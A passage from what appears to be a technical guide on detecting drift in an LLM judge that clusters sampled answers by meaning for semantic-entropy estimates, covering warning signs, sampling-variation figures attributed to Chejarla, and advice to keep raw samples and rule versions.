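- The share of questions with a single cluster, or with every answer in its own cluster, changes suddenly. A change in how the judge words its verdicts can cause this.
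- Semantic entropy is higher than the entropy over exact wordings. Grouping by meaning should only merge identical strings, never separate them, so this points to a bug or to a judge with random verdicts.
- A cluster contains two different numbers, or both a statement and its negation.
- Long answers end up in different clusters from short ones, or the clusters follow the model that wrote the answers.
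- Shuffling the answers changes the winner.

Some variation comes from sampling alone. When Chejarla drew five fresh samples per question, the answer chosen by vote changed on 12.1% of items, and the decision on whether all five samples agreed changed on 9.9%. A change on a handful of questions is therefore weak evidence that the judge has got worse. Rerunning the judge on stored samples removes the sampling variation, so any remaining change comes from the judge.

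That requires keeping the raw samples and the version of the matching rule that the program used, as Chejarla recommends. Chejarla also warns that a new rule can turn a past agreement into a disagreement after the program has acted on it. A person should review those cases, and the old record should stay unchanged.
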